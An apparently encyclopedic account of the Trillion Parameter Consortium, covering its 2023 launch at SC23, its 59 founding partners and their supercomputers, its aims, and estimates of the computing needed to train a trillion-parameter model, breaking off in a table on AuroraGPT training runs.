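# The Trillion Parameter Consortium: its launch in November 2023 and its founding members

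## How the consortium was formed and presented at SC23

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) is an international group of national laboratories, supercomputing centres, universities and companies that formed in 2023 to build large AI models for science. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory outside Chicago, announced it on 10 November with 59 founding partners. The following week, Argonne's staff presented it in Denver at SC23, the main annual supercomputing conference. TPC's members run their own model-building projects and use the consortium to share data, methods and expertise. By May 2026 it had 2,000 participants from over 100 organisations (Bernhardt, 2026, *Accelerating AI for Science and Engineering At Scale*), and membership was open to any qualified organisation worldwide.

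The consortium's name refers to the size of a model, which is usually measured by its number of parameters. A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training sets their values. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a language model typically learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks.

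Engineers measure training computation in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. An exascale computer can do at least 10^18 per second at the precision scientific simulations normally use. Such machines are rare, and in the United States they belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), which has 17 national laboratories. The first American exascale computer, Frontier, is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and the second, Aurora, is at Argonne. The people who build and use these machines meet every November at the SC conference, which includes papers, panels, workshops and an exhibition where companies and laboratories run booths.

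### The run-up, from 2020 to the summer of 2023

Much of what is known about TPC's beginnings comes from the slides of its kickoff meeting, Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Generative AI for Science*. In them, the organisers date their first work on the feasibility of trillion-parameter foundation models for science to 2020. Charlie Catlett, the Argonne computer scientist who later became TPC's executive director, gave a later starting date in slides he supplied for Martin (2024), *ALCF Resources and Argonne Initiatives in AI for Science and Integrated*. His account begins in 2023, when organisations in Europe, Japan and the United States started exploring whether they could build such models together. The two dates are consistent if the earlier work was Argonne's own and the search for partners came three years later.

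DOE was moving towards AI in the same years. In 2020 an advisory committee to its supercomputing research programme recommended a major departmental effort in AI for science. Workshops titled "AI for Science, Energy and Security" followed, and the organisers of the kickoff meeting based much of their case on them. The organisers listed what had changed between 2019 and 2022: the release of language models such as ChatGPT, a billion AI-predicted protein structures, AI that could write code, many new AI chips, and the first exascale machines.

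The workshops had grouped the possible uses of AI into six themes. Two were robotic laboratories that carry out experiments on their own and surrogates, which are AI models that approximate the results of slow simulations much faster. The other four were software engineering, the design of materials and molecules with chosen properties, the control of complex systems such as reactors and power grids, and foundation models for scientific knowledge. The organisers of the Trillion Parameter Consortium thought it likely that sufficiently powerful foundation models could drive many of these uses, directly or indirectly. If so, one very expensive kind of model could serve biologists, physicists and engineers, and it made sense to pool the effort in a consortium.

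The idea was unproven, and at least some of its backers knew it. The computer scientist Ian Foster, Argonne's point of contact in TPC, still presented it as a hypothesis in a March 2024 talk, *AuroraGPT* (Foster, 2024), in which he also asked whether science needed one foundation model or many. The evidence at the kickoff meeting was suggestive at best. The organisers quoted researchers who had tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on problems in chemistry, physics and quantum information and had found it "knowledgeable, frequently wrong, and interesting to talk to".

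Argonne's own exascale computer, Aurora, was also unfinished while the laboratory was recruiting partners for very large training runs. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2023), the laboratory's supercomputing centre, reported that all of Aurora was in place but that it was still validating some of the compute blades. It hoped to let in early users in the third quarter of 2023. In October 2024, Martin described the centre as deep in preparation for acceptance testing, with production use planned for early 2025.

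The kickoff slides also give a reason for the hurry. "The most capable models today are in the private sector", the organisers wrote, and they named GPT-4, Claude, ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard. Their example of an open model, Falcon 40B from the United Arab Emirates, had 40 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of the number TPC was aiming for. Scientists could use the commercial systems but could not see how the companies had made them. BigDATAwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025) later argued for TPC partly on the grounds that companies tend to keep their techniques, data and model weights (the trained values of the parameters) as trade secrets.

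Argonne had approached partners well before the project became public. Aaron Quigley, the contact at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, recalled in a post about the launch (Quigley 2023, in *NOV 10*) that Foster had come to CSIRO's Data61 earlier in the year to discuss TPC. By the kickoff meeting, the organisers could already list chip and computer makers, five DOE laboratories, many universities, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and several European computing centres. They invited anyone else interested to get in touch. Some technical work had also begun, since one slide on the software plan refers to "test shots" at an April hackathon.

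### The kickoff meeting

The kickoff slides are undated, but the organisers planned to use Claude 2 and Llama 2 to help write test questions. Anthropic and Meta released those models in July 2023, so the meeting cannot have been earlier than the middle of that month. Catlett's timeline, in the slides that Martin presented, lists an "Inaugural Workshop" at Argonne in August 2023 but doesn't give the days. The opening kickoff slide lists a 9:00 a.m. start in Central Daylight Time, which Chicago uses in summer. The kickoff meeting and the August workshop were almost certainly the same event.

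The meeting lasted several days, with some people attending in person and many more online. More than 130 people took part remotely, according to the caption of a group photograph that Argonne later published. This roughly matches BigDATAwire's report that TPC grew from an initial 150 participants.

TPC shared the agenda with AuroraGPT, Argonne's own project to train a series of scientific models on Aurora, and the two have been hard to tell apart ever since. Participants split into groups on data, on the design and testing of models, and on the running of TPC itself. According to the closing slides, TPC still needed a website, a small executive committee, a larger steering committee, some volunteers, and policies for sharing and releasing work that many people had contributed to. The organisers wanted to distinguish more clearly between common work, such as preparing data, and the models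 that individual sites would build, such as AuroraGPT and "GPT Fugaku", named after RIKEN's supercomputer.

A later meeting with a similar name, the "European Kick-off", took place in Barcelona in June 2024, when TPC was already public, and drew over 180 participants from 17 countries.

### The announcement of 10 November

Argonne issued its press release on Friday 10 November 2023, and the commercial news service Business Wire also distributed it as *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models*. The full text is in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models* (2023). In the release, Argonne set out three aims and a first division of the work, and listed the 59 founding partners with a contact person for each. Argonne's case for a consortium was that training a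 single state-of-the-art model with a trillion parameters would take months of dedicated time even on an exascale machine, so the work would need large teams from many institutions and disciplines. The release gives no budget and no expected date for such a model.

In the release, Argonne quoted only Rick Stevens, its associate laboratory director for computing, environment and life sciences and a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. He said that teams at Argonne and a growing number of other institutions were already starting work on frontier models for science, and that the partners had created TPC to speed up that work. He later joined TPC's executive committee with Satoshi Matsuoka of RIKEN and Mateo Valero of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

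Catlett, who like Stevens worked at both Argonne and the University of Chicago, seems to have done much of the organising. He was the general contact for TPC, and when the Pawsey supercomputing centre in Australia, one of the partners, reprinted the release, it credited the text to Catlett (2023). By March 2025 BigDATAwire gave his title as executive director. He and Stevens are also named on a set of TPC slides that carry the launch date, which Foster reproduced. The slides' list of founding partners has a sixtieth entry, the University of Toronto.

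TPC sent the announcement round its own community with a short covering note, and the text survives as SCI Institute's *TPC Announced with Founding Partners*, on the site of a computing institute at the University of Utah. By then more than 500 people from nearly 70 organisations had joined TPC's workspace on Slack, an online chat service. So the community was already wider than the list of founding partners, and well over three times the size of the starting group that BigDATAwire reported. The note said that more partners would follow soon, while TPC was still working out how to govern itself and how to admit members. The founding partners had, in other words, put their names to a consortium that did not yet have settled rules for joining it. (Catlett was still calling it an "informal, virtual consortium" in the slides that Martin showed a year later.)

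The two versions of the release differ in one small way. The text in TPC's note mentions only computers at DOE laboratories as examples of the exascale machines that training would require, while Argonne's version adds "multiple TPC founding partners in Japan, Europe, and elsewhere".

### Two talks at a booth in Denver

SC23 opened on Sunday 12 November, two days after the release. Argonne National Laboratory (2023) published a schedule of everything nearly 100 of its staff would contribute there, and two entries concern TPC.

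The first talk was scheduled for 8:15 p.m. on Monday 13 November at DOE's exhibition booth, number 243, where Stevens was to present "Introducing the Trillion Parameter Consortium". At 4 p.m. on Wednesday 15 November, Catlett and Prasanna Balaprakash, the contact for TPC at Oak Ridge, were to present "Community Collaboration Around Large AI Models for Science" at the same booth. The entry for their talk does not name TPC, but it describes a "new international effort" to create a global network of resources and expertise and to avoid duplication of effort. This is close to the wording of the aims in the release, so there is little doubt that the effort is TPC.

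The schedule, which runs to Friday 17 November, lists no further sessions on TPC. Several of the consortium's leading figures took part in sessions on other subjects. Stevens sat on a panel about superconducting digital computing, Valero sat on one about the future of supercomputing, and Matsuoka helped lead a discussion of an international project on what should come after exascale. Intel used the conference to report progress on its trillion-parameter project with Argonne (Converge Digest, *Argonne’s trillion parameter Aurora genAI project leverages Intel GPUs*, 2023).

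The two talks in the exhibition hall were a modest debut for a consortium with 59 partners, and neither was part of the conference's papers, panels or workshops. However, the schedule covers only sessions with Argonne staff, and people from other partners may have talked about TPC at their own booths.

The TPC partners came together over the months before SC23 and held their first meeting in August. Argonne announced the consortium two days before the conference, where Stevens and Catlett introduced it to the supercomputing community. TPC was therefore "founded at SC23" only in a loose sense. Two weeks later, on 30 November, Stevens was scheduled to give a 20-minute talk, *The Trillion Parameter Consortium* (Stevens, 2023), at a workshop on AI for the Electron-Ion Collider, a planned particle accelerator.

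### How the press covered it

Much of the coverage reprinted Argonne's press release, sometimes with a new first paragraph. *New global consortium to develop trustworthy AI models for science*, in the trade magazine Mission Critical, follows Argonne's text almost word for word. Partners adapted the release to highlight their own roles. BSC, the Barcelona centre, added "BSC among them" to the line about founding partners, and Brookhaven National Laboratory added a paragraph about what its own researchers would do. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois also produced a version, which AIwire ran on 27 November as *NCSA Helps Found Trillion Parameter Consortium* (2023). *ORNL joins global consortium focused on advancing trustworthy and reliable AI* (Ballard, 2023), published two days later on a Tennessee business news site, covered Oak Ridge's part and gave the number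 of organisations as 60.

The Decoder, an AI news site, rewrote the release in *Trillion Parameter Consortium* and changed its meaning in one place. Argonne had said that training at this scale requires exascale computers *such as* those that DOE laboratories and some founding partners were installing. The Decoder wrote that those laboratories and partners will provide the computing. That is a large difference for a project whose main cost is computer time, because Argonne had not promised computer time to anyone. The Decoder also wrote that GPT-4 had already reached a trillion parameters, which OpenAI had never confirmed.

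Other reporters covered the model but not the consortium. *The GPT to rule them all*, by Afifi-Sabet in TechRadar, does not mention TPC. It describes a trillion-parameter "ScienceGPT", which was AuroraGPT, that Argonne was training on Aurora with Intel's backing. The article drew on a report in HPCwire, a supercomputing news site, and gives progress figures that the release lacks. Argonne was limiting the training to 256 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) and was so far running tests on only 64.

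## The 59 founding partners and what they brought

Of the 59 founding partners listed in Argonne's press release, 47 were laboratories, universities or computing centres, and only ten were companies.

| Type | Number | Founding partners |
|---|---|---|
| DOE national laboratories | 13 | Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Sandia, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson |
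| US universities | 10 | Caltech, Chicago, Delaware, Illinois Chicago, Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Northwestern, Rutgers, Stanford, Utah, Virginia |
| US university supercomputing centres | 2 | National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) |
| Supercomputing centres and research institutes outside the US | 15 | AI Singapore, AIST (Japan), Barcelona Supercomputing Center (Spain), CEA (France), CINECA (Italy), CSC (Finland), CSIRO (Australia), Jülich Supercomputing Centre (Germany), Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (Germany), National Supercomputing Centre (Singapore), NCI Australia, New Zealand eScience Infrastructure (NeSI), Pawsey (Australia), RIKEN (Japan), Rutherford Appleton Laboratory (UK) |
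| Universities outside the US | 7 | ETH Zürich, Flinders, Montréal, New South Wales, Seoul National, Tokyo, Tokyo Institute of Technology |
| Companies | 10 | AMD, Cerebras, Fujitsu, HPE, Intel, Kotoba Technologies, Microsoft, NVIDIA, SambaNova, Together AI |
| Non-profits | 2 | Allen Institute for AI, LAION |

Argonne wrote that the founding partners "are from the following organizations", which leaves it unclear whether whole organisations had joined or only teams inside them. The University of Illinois, in its reprint of the release, called its own contact, the engineering professor Lav Varshney, a founding partner. Some contacts had ties to more than one partner. Shantenu Jha was the contact for both Brookhaven and Rutgers, Varshney held a joint appointment at Brookhaven, and Stevens of Argonne was the contact for the University of Chicago.

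Other lists of the founders are slightly shorter or longer. BSC's *Trillion Parameter Consortium launches with dozens of founding partners* and the version from NeSI, New Zealand's research computing service, have only 57 names, leaving out AIST and the University of Virginia. Both also misspell Jülich as "Jeülich" and name the same outdated or mistaken contacts, so they probably come from the same early draft. Oak Ridge's statement, which Ballard published at the end of November, has 60 organisations, as do the slides Foster showed in March 2024, which add the University of Toronto. Organisations were most likely still signing up while these texts went out, though Oak Ridge may have rounded 59 up.

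The "nearly 70" organisations in the covering note that the SCI Institute preserved are those represented in TPC's Slack workspace, not the founding partners. People could evidently join the workspace before their employer became a partner.

### The supercomputers

The founders' most obvious asset was computing power. The TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, is a twice-yearly list that orders machines by their speed on one mathematical test. Founding partners ran all ten of the fastest machines on the November 2023 list, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2023). TOP500's *HPCG* (2023) adds three more of their machines from the next ten places. The speeds below are in petaflops (10^15 operations a second), and exascale means at least 1,000 petaflops.

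| Rank | Machine | Founding partner | Petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frontier | Oak Ridge | 1,194 |
| 2 | Aurora (half of it) | Argonne | 585 |
| 3 | Eagle | Microsoft | 561 |
| 4 | Fugaku | RIKEN | 442 |
| 5 | LUMI | CSC | 380 |
| 6 | Leonardo | CINECA | 239 |
| 7 | Summit | Oak Ridge | 149 |
| 8 | MareNostrum 5 (accelerated part) | Barcelona | 138 |
| 9 | Eos | NVIDIA | 121 |
| 10 | Sierra | Lawrence Livermore | 95 |
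| 12 | Perlmutter | Lawrence Berkeley | 79 |
| 13 | Selene | NVIDIA | 63 |
| 18 | JUWELS Booster | Jülich | 44 |

The top ten add up to about 3,900 petaflops, or 56% of the combined speed of all 500 machines on the list. That is a large share for a group of 59, although the list covers only what owners choose to submit. DKRZ (2023), the German climate computing centre, noted that China had again reported no figures, though it might be running several exascale systems.

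Some other founders had smaller machines. The Leibniz centre's SuperMUC-NG ranked 40th, according to DKRZ. Sandia's Manzano ranked 171st and CEA's Topaze 237th in TOP500's *HPCG List* (2023), though both owners may have had larger machines. Setonix, at the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre, had ranked 15th a year before the launch, and Pawsey's *Australia’s Setonix named the fourth greenest supercomputer in the world* (2022) called it the most powerful public research supercomputer in the Southern Hemisphere.

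The TOP500 ranking is only a rough guide to a machine's usefulness for AI. Its test uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI developers usually train models at lower precision, where many chips are much faster. On a separate mixed-precision test, Frontier reached 9,950 petaflops, over eight times its standard score. Fugaku is almost twice as fast as Leonardo on the standard test but only about 9% faster on the mixed-precision one. Leonardo has NVIDIA graphics processors, which suit lower-precision work, while Fugaku has only general-purpose processors.

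A laboratory could join TPC without giving it any computer time. Argonne, for example, awards most of the time on its supercomputers through yearly peer-reviewed competitions, according to Martin's slides. A project led by TPC members would have to compete with climate scientists and physicists or ask for a share of the director's reserve. CSC, CINECA and Barcelona joined TPC and host LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, respectively. But these are EuroHPC machines, and EuroHPC, a body that pools European money for supercomputers, was not a founding partner.

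The consortium's kickoff slides listed Aurora, Frontier, Fugaku, LUMI, Polaris (a smaller Argonne system) and clusters of Cerebras machines as targets for the models. Argonne later described exascale platforms on its web page about the consortium as "provided by partners" such as the DOE laboratories, but did not say how much computing time anyone had provided.

### What the laboratories and centres offered in their own words

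Several partners published their own statements about joining, and these differ a lot in how much they commit to.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's statement was the most specific. Jha would co-lead the working group on the running and performance of pretraining, and Varshney would work on safety and governance. Shinjae Yoo, who led the laboratory's machine learning group, was already working with the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory on a foundation model for fusion research, the clearest example in these statements of two founding partners building something together.

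In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Joining Forces for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Neeraj Kumar, a chief data scientist who was to lead the laboratory's part in TPC, said that its researchers could assemble a large body of training data from climate science, biology, materials science and molecular chemistry. The laboratory named five other participating staff members. For computing, Kumar looked to "DOE's exascale systems", none of which is at Pacific Northwest. The laboratory was also more confident than Argonne about the outcome, writing that the work would ultimately produce trillion-parameter language models.

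Oak Ridge had Frontier, the fastest computer in the world, and over 300 researchers who used AI. In the statement Ballard published, Balaprakash said the laboratory expected to be "a critical resource for the consortium" and stressed security, trustworthiness and energy efficiency. He didn't say how much of Frontier the consortium could expect to use, or for which model.

NCSA, at the University of Illinois, pointed to a machine that did not exist yet. In the text that AIwire ran, the centre said that DeltaAI, due in 2024, would play "an instrumental role" in TPC's efforts and triple NCSA's computing capacity for AI. The National Science Foundation, not DOE, funds the academic computing system that DeltaAI belongs to, so NCSA gave TPC a link to a second American funder. (TACC, the other US university centre, had its director, Dan Stanzione, as its contact.)

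Barcelona and NeSI reprinted Argonne's text without adding any offer of their own, but Barcelona's staff later helped lead three of TPC's working groups.

None of these statements includes an amount of money or computer time. The partners mostly offered people and data, and the data may have been rarer. Fermilab, SLAC and Thomas Jefferson run particle accelerators, the Princeton laboratory studies fusion, and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory works on energy systems. In slides that Martin showed in 2024, Stevens described DOE as the largest producer of scientific data in the world. He was arguing for more government spending on AI, but the general point is hard to dispute. A company that trains its models on web pages would not have most of this data.

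### Universities and non-profits

The kickoff organisers wanted academics for language processing, safety and evaluation. The University of Illinois quoted Varshney as planning to work on responsible AI principles and cybersecurity for the models, and to use large language models of proteins and nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA) to look for vaccines and enzymes. The release lists only the name and a contact for most of the other universities.

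Martin's slides from mid-2024 are a better record of who did the work. They list the leaders of six working groups, on subjects from model architecture to cancer research. There are 17 leadership positions, and some people hold two. Argonne staff hold six and Barcelona staff three. The University of Chicago, Northwestern, Montréal, the Tokyo Institute of Technology, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, RIKEN and CINECA have one each. All the leaders therefore came from ten founding partners, which included four universities but no companies.

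The two non-profits are small, but they had experience of building AI in the open, which TPC needed. LAION, which began in Germany, publishes large open collections of images and captions. The Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, had made Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. Foster's March 2024 slides list Dolma among the general sources for AuroraGPT, along with "RP2", presumably the RedPajama-V2 collection from Together AI.

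### The companies

Seven of the ten companies make chips or complete computer systems. At the kickoff meeting, the organisers gave four of them (Intel, HPE, AMD and NVIDIA) the single job of optimising the software for their own platforms. This mattered because the partners' machines used different processors. Frontier and LUMI use AMD graphics processors, Aurora uses Intel's, and Fugaku uses a processor that Fujitsu designed. The other six machines in the top ten use NVIDIA graphics processors. Software that ran well on one of these machines would often need a lot of work to run well on another.

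HPE had built Frontier and LUMI, and Aurora is an Intel machine based on an HPE design. The laboratories were therefore among these companies' most important customers, so the companies had a reason to join even if no one ever trained a trillion-parameter model. IBM, which built Summit and Sierra, and Eviden, which built Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, did not join.

Cerebras and SambaNova are younger firms that design chips specifically for AI. The organisers grouped them with "AI industry collaborators", separately from the big hardware makers.

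Microsoft owned Eagle, the third-fastest machine on the list, and had developed DeepSpeed, a software library for training a model across many processors. The organisers planned to build on DeepSpeed and NVIDIA's Megatron. As OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft was the only founder with close ties to a leading commercial developer, but no source suggests that it brought OpenAI's methods or models into TPC. Together AI offered cloud computing for open models and had released training data. Kotoba was a start-up that worked on Japanese language models.

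### Who was missing

The organisers listed 28 partner organisations on a kickoff slide, and 24 of them became founding partners. The four that dropped out before the launch were Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, the AI institute Mila in Montréal, and the companies Run.AI and Dimension.AI. Mila's absence means little, because Irina Rish, the contact for the Université de Montréal, also belongs to Mila.

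The slide did not list the other 35 founders, which include all the partners from Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea, and eight of the 13 DOE laboratories. Some may already have been involved, since the slide's lists end in ellipses and Foster had visited CSIRO earlier in the year. Even so, TPC appears to have become much more international in the three months before the launch.

Four of DOE's 17 laboratories did not sign: Ames, Idaho, Savannah River and the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL). The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta is more striking. The first three had built the models that the kickoff organisers called the most capable. BigDATAwire's remark about trade secrets was part of a case for open science, not an explanation of their absence. It isn't clear whether TPC asked the four companies to join.

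There was no Chinese institution either, although China had 104 of the 500 machines on the November 2023 TOP500 list, second only to the United States with 161. No source gives a reason. A year later, in the slides that Martin showed, Stevens described a contest in AI between western democracies and "adversarial sino-russian players". He was writing about American policy in general, but DOE laboratories that work on nuclear weapons probably could not have easily shared model-building methods with Chinese laboratories.

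### Growth from 2023 to 2026

TPC gained members quickly at first and then slowly, while the number of participants kept rising.

| Date | Organisations | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 59 founding partners | over 500 on Slack | Brookhaven National Laboratory; SCI Institute |
| Mid-2024 | 81 on the roster of 22 June | over 1,000 on Slack | Martin |
| March 2025 | 82 active members | over 1,400 | BigDATAwire |
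| May 2026 | 89 entries on the roster, "over 100" in the text | 2,000 | Bernhardt |

All 59 founders were still on the June 2024 roster, and 22 more organisations had joined in the seven months since the launch. The newcomers included the US National Energy Technology Laboratory, Amazon Web Services, Harvard, Princeton, the University of Toronto, the French computing institute Inria and the Swiss national supercomputing centre.

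The roster in Bernhardt's slides of May 2026 has 89 entries but 88 organisations, because the San Diego Supercomputer Center appears twice, once by itself and once with its university. A name-by-name check shows that 58 of the 59 founders are on the roster, including the Tokyo Institute of Technology under its new name, the Institute of Science Tokyo. Only Together AI is missing, and no source explains why.

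By 2026, only eight organisations had joined since June 2024: two universities (Purdue and Arizona) and six companies (Google Cloud, Hammerspace, InspireSemi, Parallel Works, Quantinuum and Rebellions). Google's membership was through the division that sells computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were still absent, as were the Ames, Idaho and Savannah River national laboratories and every Chinese institution.

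Almost every founder was still listed after two and a half years, which is impressive, but being listed doesn't show that an organisation is active. The totals are also inconsistent. Bernhardt gave 2,000 participants from "over 100 organizations" beside a list of 88. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Trillion Parameter Consortium 2026* (2026) also gives more than 100 but calls them *member* organisations, which makes it less likely that the larger figure includes organisations whose staff take part without formal membership. The same page puts the number of active participants at just over 800. If both figures are right, more than half of the 2,000 people were no longer active or never had been.

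## The founding aims and the plan for a trillion-parameter model

TPC's founders wanted trillion-parameter models for science, but they did not set up the consortium to build one itself. Its members would build the models, and TPC would connect them. In the release, which Brookhaven National Laboratory reprinted, the founders gave TPC three aims:

- build an open community of researchers who want to create large generative models for science and engineering, and who share their methods, tools and workflows;
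- start projects and coordinate them voluntarily, so that members don't duplicate each other's work;
- create a global network of resources and expertise.

The organisers had been more candid about the second aim in the consortium's kickoff slides, where they described "loosely" coordinating projects "to build specific models at specific sites". The third aim originally included training young AI researchers, but in the release this became "facilitate the next generation of AI", which looks like an editing slip.

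The founders also divided the work into three areas. In the first, teams from each scientific field would find and prepare training data. The second covered the design, training, performance and applications of the models. The third covered capabilities that every project would need, above all better ways to evaluate a model.

In 2025 BigDATAwire quoted Catlett as saying that all the founders wanted AI models that could act as scientific assistants.

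### The technical plan

The kickoff organisers planned a series of models with 7, 70, 200 and 1,000 billion parameters. Teams would train the smaller ones first, as pilots. The organisers had not decided whether the largest should be dense or sparse. In a dense model, every parameter helps to process every token. In a sparse model, such as a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many separate blocks of parameters, so training takes much less computation than for a dense model of the same total size.

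The organisers wanted about 30 trillion tokens of training data "to start". Their slide mentions four tranches but lists five. General text and code would supply 2 to 10 trillion tokens. Biology and medicine, materials and chemistry, physics and astronomy, and climate and environmental science would each supply 1 to 5 trillion. The total ranges from 6 to 30 trillion, so 30 trillion was the most they hoped to collect.

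Much scientific data is not text, so the organisers proposed writing it out as text. A record for a gene, for example, would start with the organism, the gene's name and a description of its function, followed by the DNA sequence and then the same details for the protein. The names would also occur in ordinary papers, so the model could learn to connect the sequence with what scientists had written about it. The organisers said this needed testing. Thakur (2025), presenting Argonne's AuroraGPT project, reported that filling in simple templates from a database produced so much repetition that models memorised it. Argonne's data team was instead using language models to turn each record into a short narrative, with instructions to stick to the facts and use every field.

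A trillion-parameter model is also too big for any single processor. Training takes at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter with a common method, according to Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*. That is 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters. Each of Aurora's graphics processors consists of two tiles with 64 gigabytes each, so the model would fill at least 250 tiles before it had processed any data. The organisers planned to combine three kinds of parallelism:

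- data parallelism, in which several copies of the model work on different data;
- pipeline parallelism, in which different processors hold different layers of the model;
- model parallelism, in which several processors share the work of a single layer.

The organisers expected crashes, since the best existing models had crashed about 10 to 30 times during training, and staff would have to watch a run around the clock. A typical run has 150,000 steps. They planned to save a checkpoint (a full copy of the model's state) every 1,000 steps and restart from the latest one after a crash. Teams would test each checkpoint as it appeared, and the organisers set aside perhaps 30% more computing for evaluation and later improvement. They called the stage after pretraining, when developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant, the least developed part of the plan.

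### How much computing it would take

The organisers estimated the computation needed using the standard rule that training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition used when the model makes a prediction, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters.

They calculated the number of training tokens from the computing power of Aurora, which they assumed could do 2 × 10^19 FLOPs a second at low precision. Over 2 × 10^6 seconds, that makes 4 × 10^25 FLOPs. They called this a month of Aurora, although 2 × 10^6 seconds is only 23 days. At 6 FLOPs per parameter, a model with 10^12 parameters needs 6 × 10^12 FLOPs for each token, so the total is enough for 6.7 trillion tokens, which they gave as 6 trillion.

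The assumed speed was close to the most Aurora could do. A slide by Stevens, which Foster showed in March 2024, gives a measured speed of 180 teraflops (1.8 × 10^14 operations a second) per tile on matrix multiplication. With 127,488 tiles, that comes to 2.29 × 10^19 for the whole machine. (The slide has the wrong unit for the total.) Real training is slower because processors spend time waiting for data and for each other, and Stevens assumed 40% efficiency, or about 9.2 × 10^18 FLOPs a second. At that rate, the training times for a dense trillion-parameter model are much longer:

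| Training tokens | FLOPs needed | Time on all of Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 45 days |
| 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 151 days |
| 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | 227 days |

With the organisers' rounder figure of 4 × 10^25, the first row becomes 50 days.

Only the second row follows from their own assumptions, because they told participants to plan for "Chinchilla scaling", named after a DeepMind model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) had found that developers with a fixed amount of computing do best with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. The kickoff example has only six tokens per parameter, so the month on Aurora would have produced an undertrained model. Reaching 20 would take five months on the whole machine, and using all 30 trillion tokens would take over seven.

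Even these times are optimistic. The organisers thought that three months of exascale computing would take about nine months in practice, so five months would become 15. Argonne has also not reached the 40% efficiency that Stevens assumed. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reported that AuroraGPT's 20-billion-parameter runs used about 17–22% of the hardware's capacity. That percentage may have a different baseline from Stevens's 40%, which is equivalent to 31% of the theoretical peak given in *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Earth-system model run on Aurora. On either baseline, the AuroraGPT runs were well below his assumption.

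A sparse model would need much less computation, because the factor of 6 applies only to the parameters that are active for a given token. The largest model that Vooturi and colleagues tried on Aurora had 220 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion were active. A trillion-parameter model with the same ratio would have about 45 billion active parameters. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take a week at Stevens's assumed speed instead of five months. The comparison is rough, since sparse models are harder to run efficiently and the Chinchilla rule was for dense ones. Still, the organisers left open the choice between dense and sparse, which affected the amount of computation more than anything they had settled.

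### The case for many institutions

Argonne had argued in the release that such long training runs would need teams from many institutions, but this doesn't follow. If exascale machines are scarce, a team needs access to one, but it doesn't need 59 partners. Individual companies had built the largest commercial systems, which the founders noted were approaching a trillion parameters.

Dividing one training run among several sites is also difficult. Foreman advises keeping the processors that share a layer inside a single node, because they must exchange results at every layer. Supercomputers in Illinois, Barcelona and Kobe could hardly train one dense model together over ordinary long-distance links.

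The founders' better argument for collaborating was that no single laboratory has all the data, or the experts to judge a model's answers in every field. It also makes little sense for every site to write its own software to clean up scientific papers. Argonne's researchers, for example, made one tool to extract text from PDFs and another to find duplicates among hundreds of millions of documents, and both would be useful to anyone training a scientific model.

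There was a good case for sharing data and methods, but that sharing could succeed without producing a joint model. To train one, someone would have to give up months on a machine that other scientists were waiting to use, and TPC couldn't require anyone to do so.

### Intel's demonstration at SC23

Three days after the launch, Intel announced that Aurora had run a trillion-parameter model on only 64 nodes, and four such models at once on 256, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel details supercomputing milestones, upcoming AI chips at SC23* (2023). This sounded like a big step towards the goal.

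The 64-node run was a useful test of the software and hardware. Sixty-four nodes have about 49 terabytes of graphics memory, three times the 16-terabyte minimum for training a trillion-parameter model. But at Stevens's assumed efficiency, they would need more than 20 years to train one on 6 trillion tokens. There is no sign that Intel or Argonne ever finished training a model of that size.

### What Argonne trained

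AuroraGPT is the member project with the closest ties to TPC, and its plan had the same four model sizes. According to Thakur, Argonne pays for it from internal research funds. The team leaders he listed all appear to be Argonne staff. In March 2024, Foster expected text models to come first, followed by basic multimodal models (which also handle images and other data) in 2024/2025 and advanced scientific ones in 2025/2026.

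The first complete model was small. In an undated case study, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) reported that the team had adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3 to Aurora and trained the model on 2 trillion tokens. A slide title in ALCF's *LLMs on Aurora* (2025) gives the model's size as 7 billion parameters. An Argonne account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists a fine-tuned version with 5.93 billion. By the 6-FLOP rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes less than a four-hundredth of the computing in the kickoff example. The case study includes no test scores. It gives the project's range as 8 billion to "400 billion or more" parameters and doesn't mention a trillion.

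Argonne offers several fine-tuned versions through its online service, which is open to its staff and ALCF users, and to other DOE laboratories on request (ALCF, *AI Inference*). In August 2026, it still offered some versions whose names date them to early 2025 (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026).

By then the team had moved on to new models. Foreman gave the state of the main runs on 3 August 2026:

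| Parameters | Aurora nodes | Tokens so far | State |
|---|---|---|---|
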